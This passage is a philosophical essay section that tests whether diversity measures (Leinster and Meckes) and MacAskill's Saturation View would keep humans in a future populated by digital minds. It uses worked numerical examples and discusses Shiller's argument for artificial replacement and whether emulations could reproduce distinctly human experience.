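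This calculation treats all humans as identical, but people differ greatly. If two random humans had a similarity of 0.8 instead of 1, humans' best share at t = 0.3 would rise from 30 to 37.5 per cent. The switch would still come at t = 0.6, because when humans are a tiny share of the population, almost every pair that includes a human also includes a digital mind. Variety among humans therefore raises their best share only where the rule would already give them one.

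A similarity of 0.7 to both A and B would be hard to obtain from actual measurements, though, because two things that each closely resemble a third usually resemble each other. Suppose the planner measures similarity as the proportion of yes-or-no traits on which two kinds agree. On every trait where A and B differ, humans agree with exactly one of them. If A and B agree on only 20 per cent of traits, humans can't have a similarity above 0.6 to both, and they reach 0.6 only if they also agree with A and B on every trait the two share. So humans get no share only when no trait distinguishes them from both A and B, as one would expect from Leinster and Roff's explanation.

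With three digital kinds, the explanation makes the measure look better than it is. Suppose there are thirteen traits. On each of the first twelve, one digital kind differs from the other two, and each kind is the odd one out four times. Humans match the majority on all twelve, and only humans have the thirteenth trait. Any two digital kinds then agree on five traits, while humans agree with each digital kind on eight. If the digital kinds have equal shares, each has an ordinariness of 0.59, and humans would have 0.62. The planner therefore leaves humans out, and the trait that only they had is lost. Attribute diversity would count this as a loss if the trait had any weight.

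### More digital kinds

Leinster and Meckes show that if there are n kinds, and every pair has a similarity below 1/(n − 1), the best shares include all of them. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. With three kinds the limit is 0.5, but humans in the table still have a share at a similarity of exactly 0.5. The condition also becomes very hard to meet as the number of kinds grows. With 1,001 kinds, every similarity would have to be below 0.001.

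If 25 digital kinds have nothing in common with each other, their diversity without humans is 25, and each has an ordinariness of 1/25, or 0.04. Suppose humans have a similarity of 0.05 to every one of them. That is a weak resemblance, but it gives humans an ordinariness of 0.05, which is higher than the digital kinds' 0.04, so the planner leaves humans out. If the similarity were 0.03, humans would get a share of about 1 per cent and raise diversity from 25 to 25.06.

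Now suppose humans have a similarity of 0.9 to one of the 25 digital kinds, perhaps because it imitates them well, and nothing in common with the other 24. The planner keeps humans at a share of about 2 per cent, and diversity rises to 25.05. When the digital kinds have nothing in common with each other, humans drop out only if their similarities to all of those kinds add up to 1 or more. A similarity of just 0.05 to each of the 25 kinds would be enough, because the total is 1.25. The measure therefore favours a close copy of one kind over something slightly similar to all of them. Humans seem more likely to be slightly similar to many kinds, because their language and culture have gone into so many machines.

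Leinster and Roff prove that any kind missing from the most diverse population is "reasonably similar" to at least one kind that is present. This offers some reassurance, but the guaranteed similarity is only one divided by the greatest possible diversity, so the more varied a digital population is, the less its members need to have in common with the humans they replace. A missing kind must have a similarity of at least 0.6 to some survivor when the greatest possible diversity is 1.67, but only 0.04 when it is 25.

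The digital kinds may of course have a good deal in common with each other. If there are n of them, with a similarity of s between any two, humans get a share only if their similarity to each is below

(1 + (n − 1)s)/n

With two kinds and s = 0.2, this value is the 0.6 in the table. With a thousand kinds, it is barely above 0.2. So once there are many digital kinds, humans survive on this measure roughly if they are less like the digital kinds than the digital kinds are like each other. The outcome therefore depends on how widely engineers explore different designs. If every digital mind descended from a few successful designs, humans would have a good chance of surviving on this measure.

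With some measures of similarity, the most diverse population always includes humans. Biologists often place species on an evolutionary tree and set the similarity of two species by how late their lines split. Leinster and Meckes show that with these similarities, the most diverse population always includes every species. In the forest of oak and pine, a planner free to set the shares would keep all eleven pines, at about 5 per cent each, and give the oak nearly half. On a tree where two digital kinds had a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0.5 to humans, humans would get 44 per cent of the population, and diversity would be 1.38, compared with 1.11 without humans.

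A successionist could reasonably refuse to use a tree. Trees describe lines that split and never rejoin, but engineers can merge two designs or train one model on the output of several others. Also, no species on a tree can resemble two others more closely than those two resemble each other. That is the position in which humans are left out in the table, so choosing a tree settles the question in favour of humans before anyone has compared them with AIs.

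### What the measures leave out

The measures use only each kind's share of the population, so the population's size doesn't affect them. Leinster and Meckes point out that if half of a well-mixed forest burns down, its diversity doesn't change. Likewise, a world of thirty humans and seventy digital minds is as diverse as one with three billion humans and seven billion digital minds. Welfare doesn't affect the measures either, so a kind whose members are in constant pain adds as much as one whose members are happy. Unlike rules that reward types of experience, these measures can give full credit to robots that feel nothing.

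The rule also leaves out complexity, which the successionist set out to value. A very simple machine that resembled nothing else would get a larger share than humans who resembled many things a little. The planner therefore needs to combine diversity with complexity, and one simple way is to multiply the diversity of a population by the average depth of its members. Suppose humans have a depth of 2 and A and B a depth of 10, in the earlier case where humans have a similarity of 0.3 to each. At the 30 per cent human share that maximises diversity, the average depth is 7.6 and the combined score is 14.9, while replacing humans entirely scores 16.7. The combined score is highest, at 16.8, when the human share is about 6 per cent. Valuing complexity as well as diversity therefore still leaves a place for humans in this example, but a much smaller one, and including them raises the score by less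 than 1 per cent.

### Who could set the similarities?

The similarities matter a great deal in all these examples, and someone has to choose them. Leinster treats this as an advantage, because it makes ecologists state their assumptions. Using a measure that ignores similarity is also a choice, and an extreme one, because it treats every pair of kinds as having nothing in common. That choice would be convenient for a planner deciding about humans, because every kind would then get an equal share.

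The choice of similarity measure can change which community ecologists judge more diverse. Leinster describes a count of butterflies at a rainforest site in Ecuador. If every species counts as totally different, the canopy is at least as diverse as the undergrowth at every order. If species of the same genus have a similarity of 0.5, the undergrowth is more diverse at most orders, because three closely related species dominate the canopy. Leinster says it is of scientific interest when different sorts of similarity give opposing results, but someone deciding whether humanity should continue would have to act on one of those results.

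It is especially hard to choose a similarity between humans and AIs without assuming the answer. Leinster shows that choosing the similarity of two kinds amounts to deciding how diverse a half-and-half mixture of them is. If the mixture has diversity d, the similarity is 2/d − 1. The switch at 0.6 corresponds to a d of 1.25, so in the example with A and B the planner keeps humans only if an equal mixture of humans and either digital kind counts as more than 1.25 kinds. Someone who simply asserts that it does, or a successionist who asserts that it doesn't, has not derived their conclusion from a theory of diversity.

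Most of the usual biological methods don't apply to AIs, which have no genome and belong to no genus. Lists of traits can cover both humans and machines, but whether the rule keeps humans then depends on which traits are listed. Suppose two digital kinds, A and B, agree on six of ten mental traits, and humans agree with each of them on eight. Humans then have no distinctive trait, and the best human share is zero. If the list also includes ten bodily traits that humans have and both digital kinds lack, the similarity of A and B rises to 0.8, the similarity of humans to each falls to 0.4, and the best human share rises to 45 per cent.

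Leinster and Meckes mention two other ways to judge similarity, both from communication theory. Two symbols might count as similar if people easily mistake one for the other, and two colours if one is an acceptable substitute for the other in an image. People could apply both tests to humans and AIs, but the results would depend on the circumstances. Someone exchanging typed messages with an AI may well mistake it for a human, while someone in the same room would not. An AI that is an acceptable substitute for an accountant may be no substitute for a child's mother. The planner would still need to say who is judging and for what purpose.

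The likely judges all have a stake in the result, because humans gain from a low figure and AIs that could use the resources gain from a high one. The fairest procedure might be to agree on a method using pairs in which nobody has a stake, such as octopuses and crows or two unrelated programs, before applying it to humans. This would prevent the crudest cheating, but the judges would also have to accept the result if it favoured replacement, and many people would take such a result as proof that the method was wrong.

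Even judges who agreed on how far apart all the kinds were would still have to choose how to turn distance into similarity. A common way is to turn a distance d into e^(−d), where e is about 2.718, but Leinster notes that the choice of e is arbitrary, as is the unit of distance. Suppose four digital kinds have a similarity of 0.2 to each other and humans have a similarity of 0.44 to each. Humans get a share only if their similarity is below 0.4, so the planner leaves them out. If the judges double every distance, all the comparisons between distances stay the same, but each similarity is squared. The digital kinds now have a similarity of 0.04 to each other and humans have 0.19 to each. That is below the new limit of 0.28, and the best population is about 10 per cent human.

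## When does a rule that rewards varied experience keep humans?

A successionist who cares about conscious experience can turn to the Saturation View, which rewards variety among good experiences rather than among kinds of being. The philosopher William MacAskill developed it with Christian Tarsney and set it out in a draft, Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026). He wanted to repair a theory of which populations are better than others, not to decide whether humans should survive. But the view is precise enough to show when rewarding varied experience would favor keeping humans.

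### The monoculture problem

Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by their sum of wellbeing. *Eigenism* (2026) argues that a utilitarian should therefore want humanity to replace itself if the resources that keep one fragile human alive could support many contented digital minds.

MacAskill thinks the arguments for total utilitarianism are fairly strong, but he dislikes the population it would lead to. Engineers could search for the design of mind that yields the most welfare from given resources, then copy it as many times as physics allows. He calls this the monoculture problem. *Replication Ethics* (Kent, 2017) asks whether running one emulated life N times would be worth about N times as much as running it once, or only about the same. Kent points out that N copies need one brain scan while N different people probably need N, so anyone who thought the two groups equally worthwhile would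 choose the copies.

Most other theories of population ethics have the same problem, because they accept two principles that together favour copies. According to *Pareto*, if two worlds contain the same individuals, and one is better for some of them and worse for none, that world is better. According to *Anonymity*, two worlds are equally good if they have the same number of individuals at each level of welfare.

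Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal lead very different lives, with welfare levels of 8, 9 and 10. By Pareto, the world would be better if Ann and Ben rose to 10 and stayed as different from Cal as before. A world with three exact copies of Cal also has three lives at level 10, so by Anonymity it is as good as that improved world. It is therefore better than the original world of Ann, Ben and Cal.

The proof doesn't rely on adding up welfare, so switching to average welfare or giving extra weight to equality doesn't avoid the conclusion. MacAskill therefore gives up both principles in their general form. He keeps restricted versions that compare only worlds with the same types of experience, so making someone better off is still an improvement as long as variety stays the same.

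### From welfare to illumination

MacAskill pictures the possible kinds of experience as points on a colour wheel in the dark, with a tiny light above each point. Every good experience sends current to the light at its own point and to the lights nearby. The first few experiences in an area brighten it noticeably, but later ones add less and less. The best world lights the wheel most fully.

Each point on the wheel is a *type*, a qualitative sort of experience such as awe, affection or cosiness. How good an experience is doesn't form part of its type. A *metric* gives the distance d(t, s) between any two types t and s, and a *measure* μ gives the size of each region of the landscape. Each experience also has a *reach* R, the distance at which it stops affecting other types. An experience of type t with positive welfare u adds to the *intensity* at type s by

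u × κ(d(t, s)/R(u))

where κ falls from 1 at distance zero to 0 at the edge of the reach. Adding up these amounts for every good experience in the world gives I⁺(s), the total positive intensity at s. Bad experiences have a separate total, I⁻(s).

A *saturation function* φ converts intensity into illumination. It rises ever more slowly and approaches 1 without exceeding it. MacAskill's toy version uses φ(x) = x/(x + 1), so an intensity of 1 gives an illumination of 0.5 and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75. Finally, each type has a *cap* C(s), which is the value available there at full brightness. The value of the world is

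V = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

The integrals add up illumination over the whole landscape, weighted by the caps and the size of each region. The caps have a finite total, so there is a limit to how good a world can be.

Suppose an experience has a welfare of 6 and adds half that intensity to one neighbouring type. With caps of 1, it contributes 6/7 at its own type and 3/4 at the neighbour, or 1.61 in total. An exact copy would add only 0.17, while an equally good experience in an empty part of the landscape would add another 1.61.

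The copy still adds some value on this view. An older idea counts two people with identical experiences as one person, so an exact copy adds nothing, but a version that differs only in the shade of one background object adds its full value. MacAskill, in *The Saturation View: responses to the comments*, objects that the best future would then consist of huge numbers of lives with only trivial differences. On his own view, a copy and a trivially altered version lose value at practically the same rate, so engineers couldn't fill the landscape by making a million slight variations of one mind.

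Humans are safer on the Saturation View than on Leinster's measures of diversity, which can be higher without humans even when keeping them requires no sacrifice. On the Saturation View, adding a good experience never lowers a world's value. If human and AI experiences fall in separate parts of the landscape of possible experiences, the value of both populations together is the sum of their separate values, so a billion humans add as much value alongside a trillion digital minds as alongside a thousand.

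But digital minds might supply the value of human types of experience by having similar ones. MacAskill's toy version has a three-by-three grid of experience types. An experience in one of the eight outer cells adds value to its own cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. Copies of a single experience in the middle of an edge add value to six cells, so their total value stays below 6 no matter how many there are. Experiences spread over all eight outer cells can bring the total close to 9, because they also add value to the centre, where only barely good experiences are possible. MacAskill allows better experiences to add value to cells farther away. If human experiences were barely good and digital minds had far better ones of neighbouring types, human experiences could, like those in the centre cell, add almost nothing.

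MacAskill confines barely good experiences in this way to avoid the philosopher Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population of barely good lives is better than any given population of excellent ones. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill also posted *The Saturation View*, calls the restriction an ad hoc patch, since barely good lives might be even more varied than excellent ones. MacAskill has two defences: some experiences, such as creative insight, don't come in a barely good form, and the landscape only needs to represent variety "worth having", which people must judge for themselves. The second defence is more secure, but it makes the size of the human region partly a matter of judgement.

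### Ten regions, one of them human

Suppose the landscape has ten regions of equal size, each with a cap of 1, and each experience affects only its own region. Digital minds can have the experiences in nine regions, where each unit of resources produces 10 units of welfare. Only humans can have the experiences in the tenth, where each unit produces 1. The saturation function is x/(x + 1), and a planner has 9 units of resources to allocate.

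Without humans, the planner would spend 1 unit on each digital region. Each would have an intensity of 10 and an illumination of 10/11, for a total score of 8.18. At that point, further spending on a digital region would raise the score at a rate of 10/11², or about 0.08 per unit of resources. The first spending on humans would raise it at a rate of 1. The planner should therefore move resources to humans until the two rates are equal. If each digital region gets x and humans get h, this happens when

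10/(1 + 10x)² = 1/(1 + h)²

Since 9x + h must equal 9, humans get about 1.83 units, or 20 per cent of the resources, and the score rises to 8.64. Total welfare falls from 90 units to about 73, so a total utilitarian would give humans nothing.

The size of the budget makes a large difference:

| Resources | Best human share | Score with that share | Score without humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
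| 5 | 16% | 7.86 | 7.63 |
| 9 | 20% | 8.64 | 8.18 |
| 100 | 25% | 9.85 | 8.92 |

Below a budget of about 1.95, the planner gives humans nothing, because the digital regions are still dim enough that every unit adds more value there. So a rich civilisation has more reason to keep humans than a poor one. But a civilisation that followed the rule at every stage could let humans die out while it was poor and regret it once it was rich.

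In this example, humans are a tenth as efficient as digital minds, and they survive only because digital minds can't have the experiences in the tenth region. If digital minds could have those experiences, and were as efficient there as elsewhere, the planner would have no reason to give humans any resources.

### How much of the landscape is human?

Humans may account for far less than a tenth of the landscape. In his responses to comments, MacAskill says that a future made up entirely of joyful and highly diverse lives could still achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. His example is a future with many human-inspired and human-originating lives but no inhuman, AI or alien-like ones.

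The same reasoning suggests that a future without humans might leave out very little of the landscape. If all human-derived kinds of life would cover only a small part of it, living humans would cover at most that much, and probably less. Suppose there are 1,000 regions instead of ten, only one of them human, and the planner has 999 units of resources. The best plan still keeps humans, giving them about 0.25 per cent of the resources, but it scores only 0.06 per cent more than replacing them. Small errors in the planner's other estimates could easily outweigh that difference.

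However, a future without humans misses little only if digital minds fill the rest of the landscape. A digital monoculture would also miss almost everything, and adding humans could then increase its value greatly. The result also depends on the caps. A defender of humanity could give the human region a cap of 999, which would make it worth as much as all the other regions together. The formal view allows this, but the defender would be assuming that human experience is special instead of deriving it from the value of variety.

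MacAskill favours two further assumptions that affect how much is at stake. One is *tiny reach*, the assumption that no single experience lights more than a very small fraction of the landscape. He thinks getting close to the best possible world would take trillions of trillions of different forms of life or experience. If each experience can light at most one part in 10²⁴, then 100 billion people with a billion different experiences each could light at most one part in 10,000. More people could light more, but at this rate it would take an astronomical number of them to add much to the total.

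With a tiny reach, each experience covers only the possible experiences very similar to it, so humans contribute a small fraction of what is possible. But that contribution is also harder to replace without deliberately creating humanlike experiences. Digital minds would be unlikely to cover the human region by accident, because experiences only somewhat like ours would fall outside it.

The other assumption is *soft saturation*, on which value rises almost in proportion to welfare until there are very many similar experiences. This can happen in two ways, which have opposite effects on humans. The first is that filling each region might take an enormous amount of welfare. If every region in the ten-region example needed a thousand times as much welfare to become half lit, the budget below which humans get nothing would rise from 1.95 to about 1,950. MacAskill suggests it might take trillions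 of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to a type's limit. A civilisation of ordinary size would then behave almost exactly like a total utilitarian and replace humans with anything more efficient.

Alternatively, the curve could stay almost straight until a region is nearly full and then flatten abruptly. MacAskill's example is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), with k = 10. In the ten-region case, this curve lowers the budget at which humans first get a share to about 1.10, because the digital regions fill sooner. With a budget of 9 units, humans get 47 per cent, because more welfare in the digital regions would add almost nothing.

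Soft saturation weakens MacAskill's claim about human-derived futures in the same way. A small human-derived civilisation would still be far from the best possible world, but making its lives more varied would hardly help until some regions began to fill. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explain in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* that any such smooth curve is nearly straight over a small enough stretch. Whether our descendants could get beyond that stretch depends partly on whether past and alien lives count towards the same limit.

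### Borrowing the structure for complexity

The Saturation View doesn't reward complexity as such. MacAskill lists complexity among the characteristics that can distinguish types, so a complex pleasure counts as different from a simple one but not as better. A successionist who values complexity itself would have to change what the view treats as a source of value.

Variety would give some reason to keep humans alongside AI successors if it matters apart from anyone's welfare. Schwitzgebel (2026), in *The Intrinsic Value of Diversity*, imagines a planet on the far side of the galaxy that nobody here will ever see. He expects readers to hope that it has more than microbial life, that some of that life can make art and wonder about the stars, and that its inhabitants disagree about what is worth doing. The hope doesn't depend on whether variety would maximise happiness there. Schwitzgebel admits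 that he has stated this view vividly rather than argued for it.

The successionist builds a complexity version by replacing the welfare u in the intensity formula with some measure of complexity, such as logical depth. They also remove complexity from the definition of a type, just as MacAskill leaves welfare out of it. Otherwise, making a mind more complex would both raise the intensity of its region and move the mind to a new region, so the rule would count the same change twice.

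Take the depths from earlier, 2 for humans and 10 for digital minds, and treat them as the amount of depth that a unit of resources produces. With the same ten regions and 9 units of resources, the best plan gives humans 17 per cent and scores 8.79, compared with 8.18 without them. This is a much larger gain than humans brought when the planner multiplied diversity by average depth, because adding a shallow mind lowers an average but still brightens a dark region. (The sum also ignores any history that the minds share, which a strict measure of depth would count only once.)

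The complexity version has problems that the original avoids. Unfeeling machines could add as much value as conscious minds, unless the successionist counted only the complexity of experiences. Even then, an intricate agony would add as much value as an equally intricate joy. To avoid this, the successionist would have to count complexity only where welfare was positive, which would give welfare a large role in a theory meant to replace it.

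### Who benefits from variety?

The philosopher Elliott Thornley thinks a world of identical best lives is obviously better than a varied one. In a comment published on Forethought's newsletter, he argues that moving from the uniform world to the varied one would make someone worse off and, by assumption, nobody better off. He says the only justification we could offer that person is that the universe had become more varied.

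MacAskill answers that the value of variety lies in the pattern of the whole world, and that strict Pareto would also rule out any value in art, knowledge or nature beyond what they do for people. He adds that most of us wouldn't choose to live our best moment over and over, even if we never got bored. In a more varied life, some later moments might be worse than they could have been, but the life as a whole would be richer. If the boundaries between people don't matter morally, as many utilitarians believe, then variety across lives should add value in the same way.

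The comparison with a single life is the weaker reply. A commenter on *The Saturation View: Some Responses* says that we judge our own lives as wholes much more readily than we judge collections of other people's lives. A varied world has no one who experiences all its joys, as a varied life does.

MacAskill's first reply is stronger, and Thornley's objection has less force in the case of humans and AIs. Pareto compares worlds that contain the same individuals. If a planner chooses between keeping humans and creating more digital minds, the choice affects which individuals exist, so keeping humans needn't make anyone worse off. Pareto does apply if the planner takes resources from existing digital minds. But someone who values complexity for its own sake already accepts that a world can be better without being better for anyone, so they can hardly reject variety for implying the same thing.

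Another reader of Forethought's newsletter objects that, on this view, if nobody had ever eaten an M&M or anything like it, and blissful lives of a certain sort were already plentiful, giving one person an M&M could be better than giving any number of people that bliss. The same kind of trade-off protects humans in the ten-region example. With 100 units of resources and no humans, each digital region has an intensity of 111, and a small amount of human welfare would add about 12,600 times as much value as the same amount of extra digital welfare.

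MacAskill can reply that, under soft saturation, such cases arise only among astronomical numbers of near-copies, where our intuitions may be unreliable. But then the view also protects humans only once there are that many near-copies. Anyone who uses the view to defend keeping humans has to accept that a little human welfare can outweigh a great deal of welfare in digital minds.

A commenter, Vitalik, raises a related worry about inequality. He imagines a billion people with equal, fairly good lives and one spare unit of resources. The view might recommend giving it all to one person, because the world is full of ordinary people but has no wealthy tycoons. MacAskill accepts that this can happen, but says the person's life must change in kind, because merely making someone richer or happier doesn't create a new type of experience. When variety stays the same, inequality is never an improvement,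 and it is worse under a version of the view that gives priority to the worse off. MacAskill also prefers to apply the view to experiences instead of whole lives, partly to avoid favouring people with unusual lives over others who are worse off.

### New kinds of suffering

Rewarding varied joys raises the question of how to treat varied suffering. MacAskill asks readers to compare a hell in which everyone suffers a different torture with one containing only copies of the worst-off victim. He leans towards thinking the varied hell is worse, but isn't confident. If he is right, suffering that only humans feel counts heavily against keeping them.

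Suppose the humans in the best plan for 9 units of resources produce 1 unit of suffering of a kind that no digital mind feels, along with their 1.83 units of welfare. If the view treats good and bad symmetrically, the suffering lowers the plan's score by 0.5, from 8.64 to 8.14, just below the 8.18 that the planner could get without humans. A plan with fewer humans would still score slightly higher than one with none.

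The symmetric version has a more disturbing consequence, which MacAskill calls the "cheap suffering" problem. Suppose a region already has a negative intensity of 999, which subtracts 0.999 from the world's value. Another 1,000 units of the same suffering would subtract only 0.0005 more, while one barely good experience in a dark region, with a welfare of 0.01, would add 0.0099. On this view, it is therefore better to double the suffering if that is the only way to have the good experience.

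A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum points out that torture is no less bad for its victim because others have suffered similarly. A commenter on *The Saturation View: Some Responses* infers that suffering in factory farms would matter less than people usually assume, presumably because so many animals there suffer in similar ways. The same could be true of human suffering among minds with a much wider range of experience. The successors might then count the suffering of eight billion people as scarcely worse than that of one billion.

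MacAskill considers adding up suffering without any limit, as total utilitarianism does. Additional suffering would then always count in full, but goodness would still have a limit, so sufficiently vast suffering could outweigh the best possible future. A planner would have to give up a near-certain paradise to avoid a minute risk of vast suffering. This approach would also be bad for humans, because the value of their joys would saturate while their pains continued to add up. MacAskill also mentions treating all suffering as one type. Varied tortures would then be no worse than uniform ones, and human pain would get no extra weight for being new. But if that single type also saturates, suffering anywhere makes additional suffering everywhere else count for less.

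MacAskill thinks these difficulties are the strongest argument against his view, but he also thinks any view with a limit on badness will face something similar. Suppose a planner thinks the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. The planner can do nothing, or accept a gamble that adds one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. If the existing suffering is great enough, a planner who maximises expected value under such a view will take the gamble. The problem is no less serious for a planner deciding how much human suffering to allow just because rival theories share it.

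### Is variety only a means?

Many critics doubt that variety matters in itself. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum says we count its value twice, because when we imagine a uniform world we picture bored people, even though the example stipulates that their welfare is just as high. MacAskill responds by imagining a wonderful moment, better than anything humans have yet felt, that never occurs because a slightly better one fills the universe. He feels that this world has lost something important. A commenter objects that this feeling might come from the usefulness of new experiences, and that someone with no memory of a pleasure might reasonably choose the same one again.

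MacAskill's comparison with art is more persuasive. The first *David* seems more valuable than its replicas, and the first journey to the South Pole seems a greater achievement than the thousandth. People who share those judgements have some reason to extend them to experiences. Applied to experiences, the judgements support keeping minds if no others have the same sort of experience, but they also support creating minds that have experiences no one has had before.

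Other views can avoid a monoculture without treating variety as a separate good. One reader notes that if a good relationship requires two people who differ, a world of clones contains less welfare than it seems to. A total utilitarian would then build varied communities, but could copy the best one without limit, and it might not include humans. *Eigenism* gives the most weight to individuals, human or artificial, who bring something irreplaceable to a community, and requires new minds to be connected with existing ones. Isolation would therefore count against a human colony that never met its successors, though the colony could have full value on the Saturation View.

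Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* defends variety because people need it to find out what is valuable. Following John Stuart Mill, it argues that nobody can know in advance which way of life will suit everyone, so a society needs "experiments in living". This gives a reason to keep humans for as long as they might discover something that digital minds would miss. It also gives a reason to distrust any planner who claims to know the whole range of possible lives and sets aside 20 per cent of the resources for human ones. The institute objects that such a planner must assume what people who haven't lived yet will discover and come to value.

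## Could digital minds supply everything distinctive about human experience?

In the ten-region example, humans get a fifth of the resources because digital minds can't have the experiences in the tenth region. But the Saturation View doesn't rule out any region for digital minds. Types are kinds of experience, regardless of who has them. If an emulation of a human brain is conscious, and its friendships and jokes feel as they would have felt to the original person, then those experiences add value at the same points on the landscape as the person's would have.

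Suppose digital minds can have the experiences in all ten regions, and produce 10 units of welfare per unit of resources in each. A planner with 9 units of resources would spend 0.9 on each region, giving each an intensity of 9 and an illumination of 0.9. The total score would be 9.0, compared with 8.64 for the best plan with humans. Replacing humans would also raise the illumination of the human region from 0.65 to 0.9.

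This is the substitution argument. It implies that the rule protects humanlike experience, and protects humans only while nothing else supplies that experience more cheaply. The substitutes needn't be very efficient. If emulations produced only 2 units of welfare per unit of resources in the tenth region, replacing humans with them would score 8.79, which is still more than 8.64. They needn't be exact either, if experiences also light nearby regions. When digital minds are ten times as efficient as humans, an experience that sends a tenth of its intensity to the human region does as much there as the same resources spent on humans. (On the tiny reach that MacAskill favours, only very close imitations would have this effect.)

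### Shiller's case for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller argues for a similar conclusion in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He assumes people will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness, emotion and the capacity for relationships. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out human failings such as cruelty, unfulfillable desires and bodies that age.

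Shiller adds a *Future Beneficence Principle* to these assumptions: if people can greatly improve the wellbeing of future generations with a comparatively small sacrifice, they should, even if this changes who will exist. He supports it by pointing out that most people think it wrong to make future generations much worse off for a small gain today, even when the people who suffer would not have existed otherwise. He finds it hard to justify a duty not to worsen the future without a matching duty to improve it.

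Shiller concludes that humanity should arrange its own extinction, because the land and energy that sustain humans could sustain artificial creatures with better lives. He doesn't propose to force anyone; each human generation could be smaller than the last, and the final one would have the company of its artificial progeny. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty or merely a good thing to do.

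To the objection that humans add to the world's diversity, Shiller replies that people differ from each other only in fairly limited ways, so the resources that support them could support a more varied community of artificial creatures. On the Saturation View, this reply doesn't answer the objection. Humans in the ten-region example occupy only one region, and the planner still keeps them because nobody else can fill it. Shiller's case depends much more on his first assumption, that engineers can reproduce every morally relevant feature of a human mind. If they can, they can fill the human region as well as all the others.

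Shiller also doubts that it is fair to create beings who are worse off in order to increase diversity. This doubt raises a difficulty for anyone who hopes to fill the human region with digital minds, because some good experiences depend on bad ones, as relief does on fear and consolation does on grief. If engineers left out fear and grief, part of the region would stay empty, but if they included them for the sake of variety, they would create beings who were worse off than they could have been. Shiller would probably answer that engineers, unlike parents, can choose how much imperfection to include. Even so, his fairness objection would apply to the most humanlike emulations as well as to human children.

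Shiller allows that a sceptic might find something valuable and irreplaceable in humans. Candidates include a biological body, mortality, relations with other living humans, and a causal history that a copy lacks.

### What makes two experiences the same type?

Whether any of these candidates helps depends on what defines a type of experience. MacAskill's draft for Forethought suggests several characteristics: the kind of pleasure involved, complexity, whether the experience is visual or tactile, what it represents, and perhaps its duration and how it changes over time. Most of these concern how the experience seems to whoever has it. Reducing Suffering's *Which Computations Do I Care About?* offers a useful test for such differences, namely whether you could tell two brains of yours apart "from the inside", without looking in a mirror or asking an observer.

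A biological body clearly affects experience. Hunger, tiredness and the warmth of another person's skin are a large part of human life, and a program without a body might feel nothing like them. But the body affects experience through the signals it sends to the brain, and an emulation could receive the same signals from a simulated body. Reducing Suffering recalls a thought experiment by the philosopher David Chalmers in which silicon chips replace a person's neurons one by one, each behaving exactly like the neuron it replaces. If the person's experience stayed the same throughout, then flesh was one way of producing it. (If the experience faded, the human region would be safe, but that is a doubt about machine consciousness in general.)

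A defender could still insist that experiences produced by flesh are a separate type, but a successionist who denies that the biological substrate matters could hardly accept this. The move might also weaken the case for keeping humans. If flesh defines a type, then silicon and every other material should too. Suppose digital minds can run on five materials. The ten regions then become fifty for digital minds and one for humans, each with a cap of 1. With 9 units of resources spread over the fifty, each has an intensity of 1.8, and further spending there raises the score at a rate of 1.28 per unit. The first spending on humans would raise it at a rate of only 1, so the planner would give them nothing.

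Mortality also changes experience, since people who know they will die may love and plan differently. *Human Extinction and AI* (Lavazza and Vilaça 2024) describes this awareness as apparently unique to humans, but also suggests that engineers could program AI successors to die. Shiller makes the same point, though he grants that overcoming limits we impose on ourselves may add less to a life than overcoming limits from outside. But if a designer fixed a digital mind's lifespan, that limit would come from outside the mind, just as humans don't choose how their cells age.

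A digital mind might not fear death as humans do if it expected someone to restore it from a backup. Engineers could remove that expectation by deleting the backup and telling the mind, or by keeping the backup and lying about it. The mind's experience would be the same in both cases, though its belief that it had no backup would be true only in the first. Mortality therefore doesn't create a kind of experience that only biological humans can have.

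### Relationships and histories

Relationships with other people are harder to dismiss, because many people care about more than how a relationship feels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, which Lavazza and Vilaça use as a model, a mother plans for a robot to imitate her sick daughter and take the girl's place if she dies. Even if the imitation were perfect and the mother forgot the exchange, many people would think she had lost something. A reader of MacAskill's newsletter describes the underlying disagreement as being about whether welfare depends only on someone's internal states or also on what happens around them.

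The Saturation View is compatible with both answers. MacAskill counts experiences by default, but he allows versions that count other events that make a life go well, such as achievements and satisfied preferences. On one of those versions, a real friendship could belong to a different type from a convincing illusion of one.

But this doesn't favour biological humans over emulations. If two emulations love each other, neither is under an illusion. They lack only a relationship with a *biological* human, and giving that relationship its own region would again assume that flesh matters. A successionist who values friendships between very different beings might not need humans for them either, since engineers could presumably build digital minds that differ from each other at least as much as humans and AIs would.

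The last candidate is causal history. Someone could create a digital mind with memories of a childhood that never happened. The memories might feel just like a human's, but they would be false. Minds derived from actual people wouldn't have this problem. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, describes making them by gradually replacing parts of a brain or by scanning it and loading the result into a computer. In both cases the emulation's memories come from a real human life. An objection based on history therefore counts against minds with invented pasts, but gives much less reason to prefer biological humans to their uploaded descendants.

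MacAskill even suggests, speculatively, that history may not matter. He imagines a teleporter that malfunctions and breaks the causal link with the traveller, but by chance a perfect psychological copy appears at the other end. Intuitively, he thinks, the copy would still be the traveller. He suggests from this that a life might reach all the possible lives that are psychologically connected with it in the right way, whether or not a causal chain links them. If so, a copy with an invented past would reach the same possible lives as the person it resembled.

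Someone who wants history to count could appeal to what an experience represents. Many philosophers think that what a thought is about depends partly on its causes. A woman's memory of her mother's kitchen is about a real room, while a memory that seems identical in a newly made mind isn't about any room. If this difference affects an experience's type, the new mind can't supply the type of experience the woman has. But then two people who remember different kitchens in exactly the same way would also have different types of experience. Engineers could also create variety by giving identical minds separate, identical-looking kitchens to remember, which doesn't seem to be variety worth having.

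A successionist who values logical depth also cannot easily value history for its own sake, because Bennett's measure concerns the *evidence* of a long history inside an object, and a faithful copy contains the same evidence.

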